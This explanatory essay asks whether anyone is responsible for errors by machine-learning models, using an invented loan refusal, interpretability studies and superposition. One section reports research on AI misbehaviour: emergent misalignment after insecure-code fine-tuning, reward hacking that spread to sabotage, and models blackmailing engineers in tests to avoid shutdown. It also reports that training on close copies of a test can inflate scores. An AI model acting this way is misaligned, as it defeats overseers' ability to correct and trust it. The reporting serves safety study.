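# Errors no one can be held responsible for: inscrutability, self-programming and arbitrariness in machine learning models

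## What it means for a trained model to err, and for someone to answer for it

Machine learning is a way of building software in which people supply examples and a goal, and an automatic procedure works out rules that fit them. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use the resulting software to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, parole or a job. Some of those decisions are wrong. When a loan officer decides badly, there is a person to ask about it, but philosophers have disputed for two decades whether the same is true of software whose rules nobody wrote. Much of the dispute concerns three properties of such software: people cannot easily follow how it works (inscrutability), an automatic procedure produces its rules (self-programming), and some of its decisions depend on choices that nobody had a good reason to make one way or the other (arbitrariness).

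### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for $8,000. The lender uses a model from an outside developer, and the model estimates a 24% chance that she will default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so its software rejects her within seconds, and no employee reviews the decision. A loan officer at a second lender reads the same file, finds nothing worrying and approves the loan, and she repays every instalment. When she complains to the first lender, its staff find no mistakes in her file and no bug in the software. The developer's engineers can rerun the calculation and get exactly the same result, but neither they nor anyone at the first lender can explain why the model gives her 24% rather than 15%.

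Each part of this has a counterpart in real lending, though how often they all occur together is hard to say. In European banks people still make most credit decisions with a model's help, but banks sometimes automate small retail loans, according to an annex that the ECB (the European Central Bank) published in 2025. It accompanied an article by Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), *AI’s impact on banking*, who held workshops with 13 banks and found that a few lacked full transparency about how some of their models reach results. In Britain, the Bank of England, in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reported that 75% of financial firms were using AI and that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses. Nearly half of the firms using it had only a "partial understanding" of it, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.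 (Those figures cover every use of AI, not just credit.)

The CFPB, the US federal consumer-finance regulator, warned in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that some models make it difficult or even impossible to identify the specific reasons for refusing an applicant. The bureau added, in a passage that Banking Dive quoted, that even the developers may not know the model's reasoning. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with the other guidance that PYMNTS listed in *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but a statute and its regulation still require lenders to give applicants reasons.

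A dispute much like the invented one reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025). As the Court of Justice recounted in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found that the firm had given her neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor an adequate reason for withholding it. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret, so perhaps somebody at the firm could have explained the result but refused. The invented case differs because nobody can explain the result, even though everyone is willing to.

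### Models, training and running

A model is a function, a fixed procedure that takes an input, here the entries in a loan application, and gives an output, here an estimated chance of default. The numbers the procedure uses to calculate the output from the input are its parameters. A very simple credit model has one parameter for each entry, so a missed payment might add 0.8 to a risk score and each year in the same job might subtract 0.1. A model built from decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the applicant) can have many thousands of parameters, such as the income at which one branch splits from another. Neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units, can have billions. The banks that Singh and colleagues studied mainly used trees for credit scoring and kept neural networks mainly for detecting fraud.

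Training, rather than a person, sets these numbers. The developer collects training data, in this case records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid, and picks an objective, which is the quantity that training should raise or lower. A common choice is the average gap between the predicted chance of default and what happened. Training then adjusts the parameters in many automatic steps until the objective stops improving.

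Some parts of this process are random, such as the starting values of a neural network's parameters or the order in which the procedure works through the records. A computer draws them from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. A developer who reuses the same seed and set-up can normally reproduce the same model, but a different seed produces a somewhat different one. Berber and Srećković (2023) point out in *When something goes wrong* that feeding in the same data in a different order can be enough to change how a model behaves.

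Running a model, unlike training it, doesn't change its parameters. None of the 13 banks in the European workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, because they wanted it to remain stable and auditable. So the woman's application would have got 24% on any day that month, and so would an identical application from someone else. Berber and Srećković use "non-determinism" both for models that give different outputs for the same input and for training that produces different models from the same data. Only variation in training matters for a model like the lender's.

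In the invented case, the developer chose the training data, the objective and, probably without a thought, the seed. The lender chose to buy the model and set the cutoff at 20%, without which the 24% would have had no consequence. But nobody chose the parameters, which turned this woman's file into 24%.

### Three things people call an error

Her refusal involved a wrong prediction about one person. Her repaying the second loan does not prove that the 24% figure was wrong, since 76 out of 100 people with a true 24% risk would repay. But the second lender's officer saw the same file and found nothing to worry about, which is some reason to think that the model's estimate was wrong and that she was not just one of those 76. Most disputes about individual predictions will have to rely on evidence like this, which falls short of proof.

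A systematic fault affecting a group, by contrast, shows up only when someone compares many decisions. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, set out in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest's model used the average default rate at the applicant's college or university as an input. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

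The objective can also be wrong, and a model may meet it perfectly while doing harm. American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm that scored patients' risk by their past medical costs to decide who should get extra care. Berber and Srećković cite it as a case of bias because it favoured groups with better access to care and more money to pay for it, and so gave white patients priority over Black patients who were equally ill. Even a perfect forecast of costs would not have helped, since cost was the wrong thing to forecast. A lender could make the same mistake by training a model to predict profit per customer and using the output to measure creditworthiness, since people who pay late and run up fees would score well.

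These can overlap, and the hospital algorithm was a fault affecting a group as well as a bad choice of target. The distinction matters because, in the cases of the college default rate and the medical costs, an investigator can identify a decision that somebody made and could have made differently. Identifying one is not always easy, and Berber and Srećković think that undiscovered bias in a system built in good faith can also blur who is responsible. In the refused applicant's case there is no such decision, or at least nobody has found one.

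### Certain to err, but on whom?

Suppose the developer tested the model on 10,000 past borrowers whose records had been held back from training, and the model got 92% of them right. If new applicants resemble the past borrowers, the lender should expect around 80 wrong decisions in every thousand, including both refusals of people who would have repaid and loans to people who default. If the cases are independent, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.92 raised to the power of the number of applicants, which is about 1.5% for 50 applicants and about 0.02% for 100. A lender that handles thousands of applications can therefore be almost certain that it will wrong some applicants.

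Better training would lower the error rate, but only to a point. Suppose 100 people submit identical loan applications, and 90 of them would repay. A function gives one output for each input, so the lender has to treat all 100 alike. Approving them produces ten errors, and refusing them produces ninety. Asking more questions would separate some of the ten from the rest, but an application can't record that someone will lose their job next spring. Human loan officers face the same limit, and Berber and Srećković grant that any way of making decisions produces harmful errors. They don't find that especially troubling in itself.

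The lender can't work out beforehand which decisions will be wrong. The 92% comes from people whose outcomes were already known, and a new applicant has no outcome yet. If the lender could identify mistaken refusals in advance, it would reverse them. It does know that applicants close to the cutoff are usually the most likely to end up on the wrong side of it, but it can infer little from this about any one of them. Most wrongful refusals are also never discovered later, because someone who doesn't get the loan never has the chance to repay it. The woman in the example could show that her refusal was wrong only because somebody else lent to her.

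### Responsibility, liability and the two conditions for blame

Responsibility can mean causation, as when a worn valve is responsible for a flood, or duty, as in a lawyer's responsibilities to a client. Moral responsibility is a third sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* defines as the relation people have to their own actions and the consequences that makes it proper for others to hold them accountable. Berber and Srećković interpret this as deserving praise or blame. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds the person to whom the responsible person owes reasons. Someone is therefore responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to blame them for it or to demand that they answer for it. The refused applicant, for example, may want someone to blame or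 just someone who can explain the decision.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Responsibility and liability can each exist without the other. Berber and Srećković give the example of a false promise to a friend, which is blameworthy but does not necessarily lead to a court case. A legal system can also make a company pay for a defect that none of its staff could have caught.

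Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which Coeckelbergh traces back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could influence the outcome, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing or could have foreseen the result. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel gives the example of a truck driver who runs over a child. Suppose that the brakes failed. If the driver had kept up with the maintenance, he meets neither condition, since pressing the pedal did nothing and he had no reason to expect that. Nagel writes that he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had skipped the brake check, he is to blame, even though he had no more control in the final second than the careful driver and may have been just as surprised. He met both conditions earlier, when he could have booked the check and knew what bad brakes can do. The law might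 make even the careful driver pay, but Nagel remarks that strict liability, which is liability without fault, "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position", at least for anyone who ties blame to control.

The skipped check is an example of what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later on. Most philosophers accept that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). They agree much less about how specific foresight has to be. Some hold that a person must have foreseen the very kind of event that occurred, and others that it is enough to have believed that someone might come to harm. This disagreement matters for the lender because it knew that it would wrongly refuse some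 applicants but not that this woman would be one of them.

### The claim

Berber and Srećković argue that there may be nobody to answer for errors like this one. They call the three properties semi-autonomy, complexity and non-determinism, which correspond roughly to self-programming, inscrutability and arbitrariness. On their account, no person had direct control over the rule that produced the 24% in the refused loan, because training set the parameters. Nobody could have read that rule off the parameters beforehand, and nobody can trace the refusal to its source now, so nobody could have foreseen the error. A different seed might have put the same woman under the cutoff, in which case the refusal does not even reflect a policy that somebody considered and adopted. If everyone involved also took reasonable care, no identifiable person meets both conditions for blame, and the error is unassignable.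 The argument excludes companies that never check for bias, or that find it and carry on. Coeckelbergh credits the philosopher Andreas Matthias with the term "responsibility gap" for the wider problem, in which someone seems to be needed to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions. Berber and Srećković's claim covers only some of the errors that models make, and it leaves open whether a court could still make the lender pay.

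## How training produces the program a model runs

Berber and Srećković base their claim about control on the fact that training, rather than a person, set the parameters behind the refused applicant's 24%. But people arranged that training and chose much of what went into it. Whether they controlled the result depends on how far those choices determined it.

Self-programming means that training, not a person, produces a model's working rules. A working rule is whatever makes the model give one output rather than another for a given input. Self-programming comes in degrees. If a credit analyst decides that a missed payment adds 0.8 to a risk score, she has written that rule, even though a computer does the adding. If she only lists 20 entries that may count, and training finds a weight for each, she has written the form of the rule and training has filled it in. With a neural network, she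 doesn't even decide which combinations of entries matter. The "self" is a little misleading, because a separate procedure written by people adjusts the parameters. The term doesn't imply that the model has intentions or alters itself.

### From Turing's pupil to "Software 2.0"

The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim was to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

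Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a working example in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features. The learning procedure selected 16 of them to use at any one time and set their weights. It did this by playing the program against a copy of itself and correcting the program's scores when looking further ahead gave a different result. Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, a computer could play better than "the person who wrote the program".

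The mathematician Norbert Wiener took such programs as evidence that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers. Samuel published a rebuttal in 1960, insisting that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He was right that his code and the games it played determined every weight. But he could not have listed those weights beforehand, and he would probably have lost to the program that used them. The modern dispute about responsibility is similar, with one side emphasizing everything that people put in and the other emphasizing that they could not have known what would come out.

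Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, popularised the idea in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). As Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, explains it, a conventional programmer supplies data and an algorithm and gets a result, whereas in machine learning people supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the algorithm. (Hilbert applies the phrase "master algorithm" to machine learning in general. Domingos meant something more ambitious, a single hypothetical learner that could derive all knowledge from data.)

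Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, called the program that training produces "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of that name. He compared the training data and the design of the network to source code, the text that programmers write. Training is like compiling, the automatic translation of source code into instructions a machine can run, and the finished parameters are like the compiled program. Programmers rarely read compiled programs, just as they rarely read parameters. But a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote, and when a compiled program misbehaves, someone can usually find the faulty line in the source. When a trained model misbehaves, its training data, such as a set of loan records, may contain no such line.

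### One training step by hand

The smallest possible model multiplies its input x by a single parameter w. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the training data consist of one example, in which x is 2 and the correct output (the target) is 3. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. If the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is the squared error, then it is 2² = 4.

To see which way to move w, the procedure calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. For a loss of (wx − target)², the gradient is 2x(wx − target), so here it is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. The procedure then multiplies the gradient by a small number called the step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

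new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The model now predicts 2.6, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.16. Each repetition of the calculation brings w closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right.

| Steps taken | w | Prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | −8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.16 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 0.0064 | −0.32 |

A person chose the form of the model, the example and its target, the squared error, the starting value, the step size and when to stop. The procedure then calculated 1.3. The person's choices greatly affect the result. With a step size of 0.3, w would jump to 2.9, the loss would rise to 7.84, and further steps would make it worse. But the person didn't pick 1.3, and could have run the procedure without ever seeing that number.

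If we add a second example, in which x and the target are both 1, no value of w fits both examples. The value with the lowest average squared error is 1.4, which gives predictions of 2.8 and 1.4, so the model is wrong about both. The second example lowers the prediction for the first. Similarly, in a credit model, the records of thousands of strangers help determine one applicant's score.

With one parameter, anybody can work out 1.4 on paper before training starts, so self-programming doesn't by itself make a model unpredictable or uncontrollable. The difficulty comes with scale. In a neural network, backpropagation calculates a gradient for every parameter, and training then adjusts all the parameters together, often millions of times. No engineer can do these calculations by hand, and even the parameters' starting values are usually random.

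The decision trees that banks prefer for credit scoring are trained differently. The procedure tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount, and keeps the one that reduces the error most. Then it does the same within each branch. An analyst may limit the tree's depth, but she doesn't write the questions. If a branch splits at an income of $41,350, it is because that threshold happened to sort the past borrowers best.

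### Methods nobody specified

A single weight of 1.4 is hardly a method, but when a model has many parameters, training can produce a whole procedure that its developers never described. Hilbert mentions an agent from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. People gave it the pixels on the screen and a reward to maximise. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, the agent learned to bore a tunnel through the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and destroy bricks.

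Anyone watching the game can see the tunnel, but it took much more work to find the method inside the small network described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. The network had to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112, and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, which is called addition modulo 113. So 100 + 50 gives 37, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, together with their answers. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had stored a table of answers. Thousands of passes through the data later, it began to get the other pairs right too, which it could not have done with a stored table.

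What the network had acquired was a piece of trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. The network holds the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them using the school identity

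cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and its counterpart for sines. For each possible answer c, it then calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1, but with k = 52 it would score −0.97. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, which puts the correct answer well ahead of the others.

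Nanda and his colleagues based this on several kinds of evidence. They noticed that the network's internal numbers rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased, so they broke those numbers down into waves (a Fourier transform) and found that five frequencies accounted for nearly everything. Then they compared the parameters with the formula. Sines and cosines at those frequencies closely matched the layer that produces the answers, and most of the individual units computed simple products of such waves. Finally, they found that the network failed when they removed those five frequencies from the calculation, and did slightly better when they removed the others. This last test is the most persuasive, because a network could contain a pattern that plays no part in its answers.

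Nobody had put trigonometry into the training data or asked for it in the objective. The researchers did include a penalty on large parameters, which their experiments suggested was needed for the general method to replace the stored table. Their choice therefore favoured the trigonometric method, though they did not have that method in mind. One of the organising questions of deep learning theory, according to Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is what "implicit preference" a training algorithm imposes on the solutions it finds. An engineer who picks a standard algorithm also picks its implicit preference, which she may be unable to state.

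The network was tiny and did one task with a neat mathematical structure, yet specialists had to work hard to find its method. The case is good evidence that training can produce an unforeseen method, but much weaker evidence that people could recover the method of a large model, whose parameters are far harder to read.

### What the examples leave open

In modular addition, every pair of numbers that the researchers held back from training had one correct answer, and the network eventually learned to give it. Most training data determine the answers to new cases less clearly. A lender's records show who repaid, but many different rules fit those records equally well and make different predictions about people who aren't in them.

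The clearest experiments on this concern language models. Jermyn, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that people don't program such models directly and that the models learn their own strategies in training. Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning the holes. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model selected open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, it gave answers they called misaligned about 20% of the time. Some gave dangerous advice, and others declared that AIs should enslave humans. The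 original model gave no such answers to these questions.

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. The assistant's code was equally bad in both sets of examples, so what the model learned must have depended on something like the code's apparent purpose. The researchers had not specified that purpose as a lesson, and would have struggled to predict how far it would spread. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern later in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage, but this wider misbehaviour largely stopped when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there.

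The effects of training can also spread too little beyond the training examples. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this and how to stop it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a very similar temptation and doesn't give in. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, so examples of the right action alone had taught the model less than one might expect.

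In a quite different set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, so Claude itself has no temptation to resist. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the test, and also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on close copies of the test suppressed the behaviour that the test measured but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because a developer could mistake a good test score for a general improvement.

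Anthropic's staff had chosen the training data, but they still had to investigate what caused the blackmail, and they began with three competing explanations. The training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. They settled mainly on the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and when Claude could act on its own, it seemed to fall back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, probably including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

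Better methods have not solved the problem. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour more or less widely than developers intended, and they mostly find out which by testing. The percentages don't apply to a lender's decision trees, but the trees also have to generalize beyond their examples, and the examples don't determine how. Given these experiments, a developer who fine-tunes a language model in 2026 can't plausibly say that nobody knew narrow training could have wide effects, even if she couldn't have predicted the particular effect.

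### Learning on the job, rewriting goals and writing code

People sometimes use "self-programming" for a deployed model that keeps learning. The version of such a model that made a mistake might no longer exist when someone complains. Some of the early writing on responsibility gaps, including Andreas Matthias's, was about machines like this. The lender's model stays fixed in use, so the developer could test the exact model the lender would run.

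The training step above changes w but leaves the objective, the squared error, as the person set it. The system does not replace that objective with one of its own, although the term might also suggest this. Hilbert stresses that people always set the objective, and he regards machines that could rewrite all their objectives independently of human intentions as speculation.

AI models that write ordinary source code, however, are already common. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers have to approve the code.

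These shares measure who writes the code, and people can still direct work they don't write. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. But the following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point.

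Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

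Engineers can read AI-written code but not a model's parameters, and for responsibility this is the important difference between them. Suppose an AI agent writes the software that passes loan applications to the lender's model, and by mistake swaps the columns for years in a job and years at an address. An engineer can find the faulty line, show that it caused a refusal, and look up who approved it. That person may have approved the code without reading it. The temptation to do so must be growing at Anthropic, where engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But she could have read it, so she would be in much the same position as the truck driver who never had his brakes inspected. Similarly, if an agent writes a training script and chooses the step size or the rules for discarding records, a person can still check those choices in the script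 before training starts.

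## Why a model's parameters are hard to understand

The lender that refused the woman her loan can print out every parameter in its model and every intermediate result of the calculation. An engineer with that printout still can't say why the estimate was 24% and not 15%. People call such a model opaque, or a black box, but they also use those words for models whose owners keep them secret and for models that only a programmer can read. These three problems have different remedies.

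### Secret, unreadable or baffling

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or a state may keep its method secret. Readers may lack the technical skill to understand the method. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Berber and Srećković describe this last form, in Burrell's terms, as a mismatch between the mathematics inside a model and the way people interpret meaning. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither does much to reduce the mismatch.

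Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that inscrutability and nonintuitiveness set machine learning apart. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that people can't practically inspect or comprehend them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow its rules but can't sensibly explain why the rules should work. For example, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Secrecy and specialist knowledge, they say, have little to do with machine learning in particular. A bank could also keep a paper rulebook secret, to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the rules.

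One test for inscrutability is whether a person can work out in their head what the model will do with a given input. Four mathematical properties affect this. In a linear model, every extra year in a job changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the amount may vary, but an extra year never helps one applicant and hurts another. In a continuous model, a small change in income never makes the score jump, whereas a decision tree that splits at $41,350 can give very different scores to two people whose incomes differ by a dollar. The fourth property is dimensionality, the number of variables, and nobody can picture a graph with more than three.

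Berber and Srećković classify the difficulties differently. They call models inaccessible because they contain no explicit statement of what they have learned, so even the engineers have to infer it from the models' behaviour. They call them incomprehensible because the calculation has too many paths for anyone to trace in a lifetime, and because nobody can translate the steps into human terms. They also call models unpredictable, since the same input can lead to different outputs, but this belongs under arbitrariness, because even a ten-line rule would be unpredictable in this sense if its weights depended on the random seed. They also list secrecy, as a "somewhat artificial" obstacle that the owner could always remove.

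### Four invented credit models

Suppose a lender keeps a ten-line scoring rule secret. Outsiders can't explain why an applicant was refused, but the person who wrote the rule could easily do so, and a court could order her to, so there is still someone who could answer for a mistake.

Another lender publishes a linear model with 5,000 inputs and a weight for each, so anyone can look up how much an input moves the score. Recalculating one applicant's score by hand would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per input, and might still not produce a reason for it. Suppose she scores ten points below average, and the ten inputs that lower her score most account for only one of those points. The other nine come from thousands of tiny effects, so any short list of reasons would leave out most of what lowered her score. The model is linear and every weight belongs to a named input, but its size alone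 makes it inscrutable.

Suppose a published decision tree asks three questions and refuses renters whose street name has more than nine letters. It did well on past borrowers, and nobody knows why. An engineer can say why it refused a particular renter, and could have predicted the refusal. Selbst and Barocas would call this tree nonintuitive but scrutable. It doesn't clearly fit any of Burrell's three forms of opacity or Berber and Srećković's terms. The difference between nonintuitive and inscrutable matters for blame. A manager who reads the tree can see whom it will refuse and can delete the question, so she can't plead ignorance of the rule if she leaves it in.

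Publishing the parameters of a large neural network achieves much less. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need nearly 32 years to use each of a billion parameters once. She would then have a long list of unlabelled numbers and an output that a computer could have given her at the start. The network therefore has the same size problem as the linear model, and it is also inaccessible because no number inside it corresponds to income or job history.

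In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice, where a model has too many parts for even a competent person to check, from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand it. They think virtually every machine-learning system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. "In principle" seems too strong, because researchers did work out how the small network that learned modular addition does it. Some of the difficulty with large networks may come from missing techniques. Later techniques would do little for the refused applicant, though, because the developer had to decide, using the techniques available at the time, whether to sell the model. Wood and Rebera also note that developers may retrain a model every few weeks and replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it.

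Real products often combine several kinds of opacity. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The company kept the model's training data and number of parameters secret, but its 100-page technical paper and 60-page account of risks showed a product with many layers. The cause of any given effect might lie in the training data, one of several rounds of training, or the filters around the finished model.

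### Units without labels

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Only the network's inputs and final output have names, whereas each branch in a decision tree is labelled with the variable it tests, such as income. A parameter in the middle of the network might have the value 0.031 and connect unit 212 in one layer to unit 87 in the next, and the model's file contains nothing else about it.

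A model would be easier to understand if each unit responded to one thing that people have a word for, and some units do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units in an image-recognition network that clearly detect curves, but reports that units that respond to one such thing seemed rare in large language models. According to Zhao, a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, program code and proper names, depending on the context.

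Neurons in the brain also seem to respond to more than one concept. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a brain cell known for responding to pictures of the actress. The same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. According to the paper, a more plausible theory is that the brain represents a concept by a combination of many neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

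Some of this mixing is harmless. Suppose a network represents "renter" by activating one unit and "recently moved" by activating another. If training had rotated this arrangement by 45 degrees, each unit would respond to both facts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show that rotation loses no information, since anyone who knows the angle can reverse it. But a network can also represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition, and then no rotation will give each concept its own unit.

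### Three features in two units

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Suppose two units have to store three features of a loan applicant: a recent house move (A), a missed payment (B) and a change of job (C). The two activations form a pair of numbers, which is a point on a plane. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1 on that plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

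A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded. The network stores several features at once by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two products. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and for B it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

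| Features present | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 for B and C are interference caused by A. Many networks include an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it removes the interference, so a single feature is recovered exactly. With A and B present, only those two features have positive readings, but at half strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel out, so an applicant with every warning sign looks identical to one with none. Shi and colleagues note that no method of reading could tell these two applicants apart.

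Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three arrows to represent red, green and blue. A dark red, with red at one-third strength and no green or blue, gets the same pair of numbers as a salmon with red at full strength and green and blue at two-thirds. If every colour contains at most two of the three, the pair always identifies the colour. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are present at once.

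An engineer who looked only at the first unit would learn little, because an activation of 0.5 could mean A with B, A with C, or A alone at half strength. The directions of the arrows represent A, B and C, and nobody has a list of such directions for a trained network.

Training can produce such an arrangement because sharing a unit reduces error. Shi and colleagues show this with a single unit that has to store two independent features, each present with probability p. If the unit stores only one feature, the network misses the other whenever it occurs, and the average squared error is p. If the unit stores one feature as 1 and the other as −1, the network fails only when both occur and cancel out. This happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the average is 2p². When each feature occurs in 5% of cases, sharing the unit cuts the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

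Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Bigger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

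Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what their toy networks implied about real ones. Four years later, Ivanitskiy and colleagues see ample evidence of superposition in trained systems. In one study they cite, the representation of the word "tie" was a mixture of elements, the most important of which related to clothing and to competition records. Researchers know the features of a toy network because they put them there. But they usually have to estimate the features of a trained network, as Shi and colleagues stress, using tools whose results also need checking.

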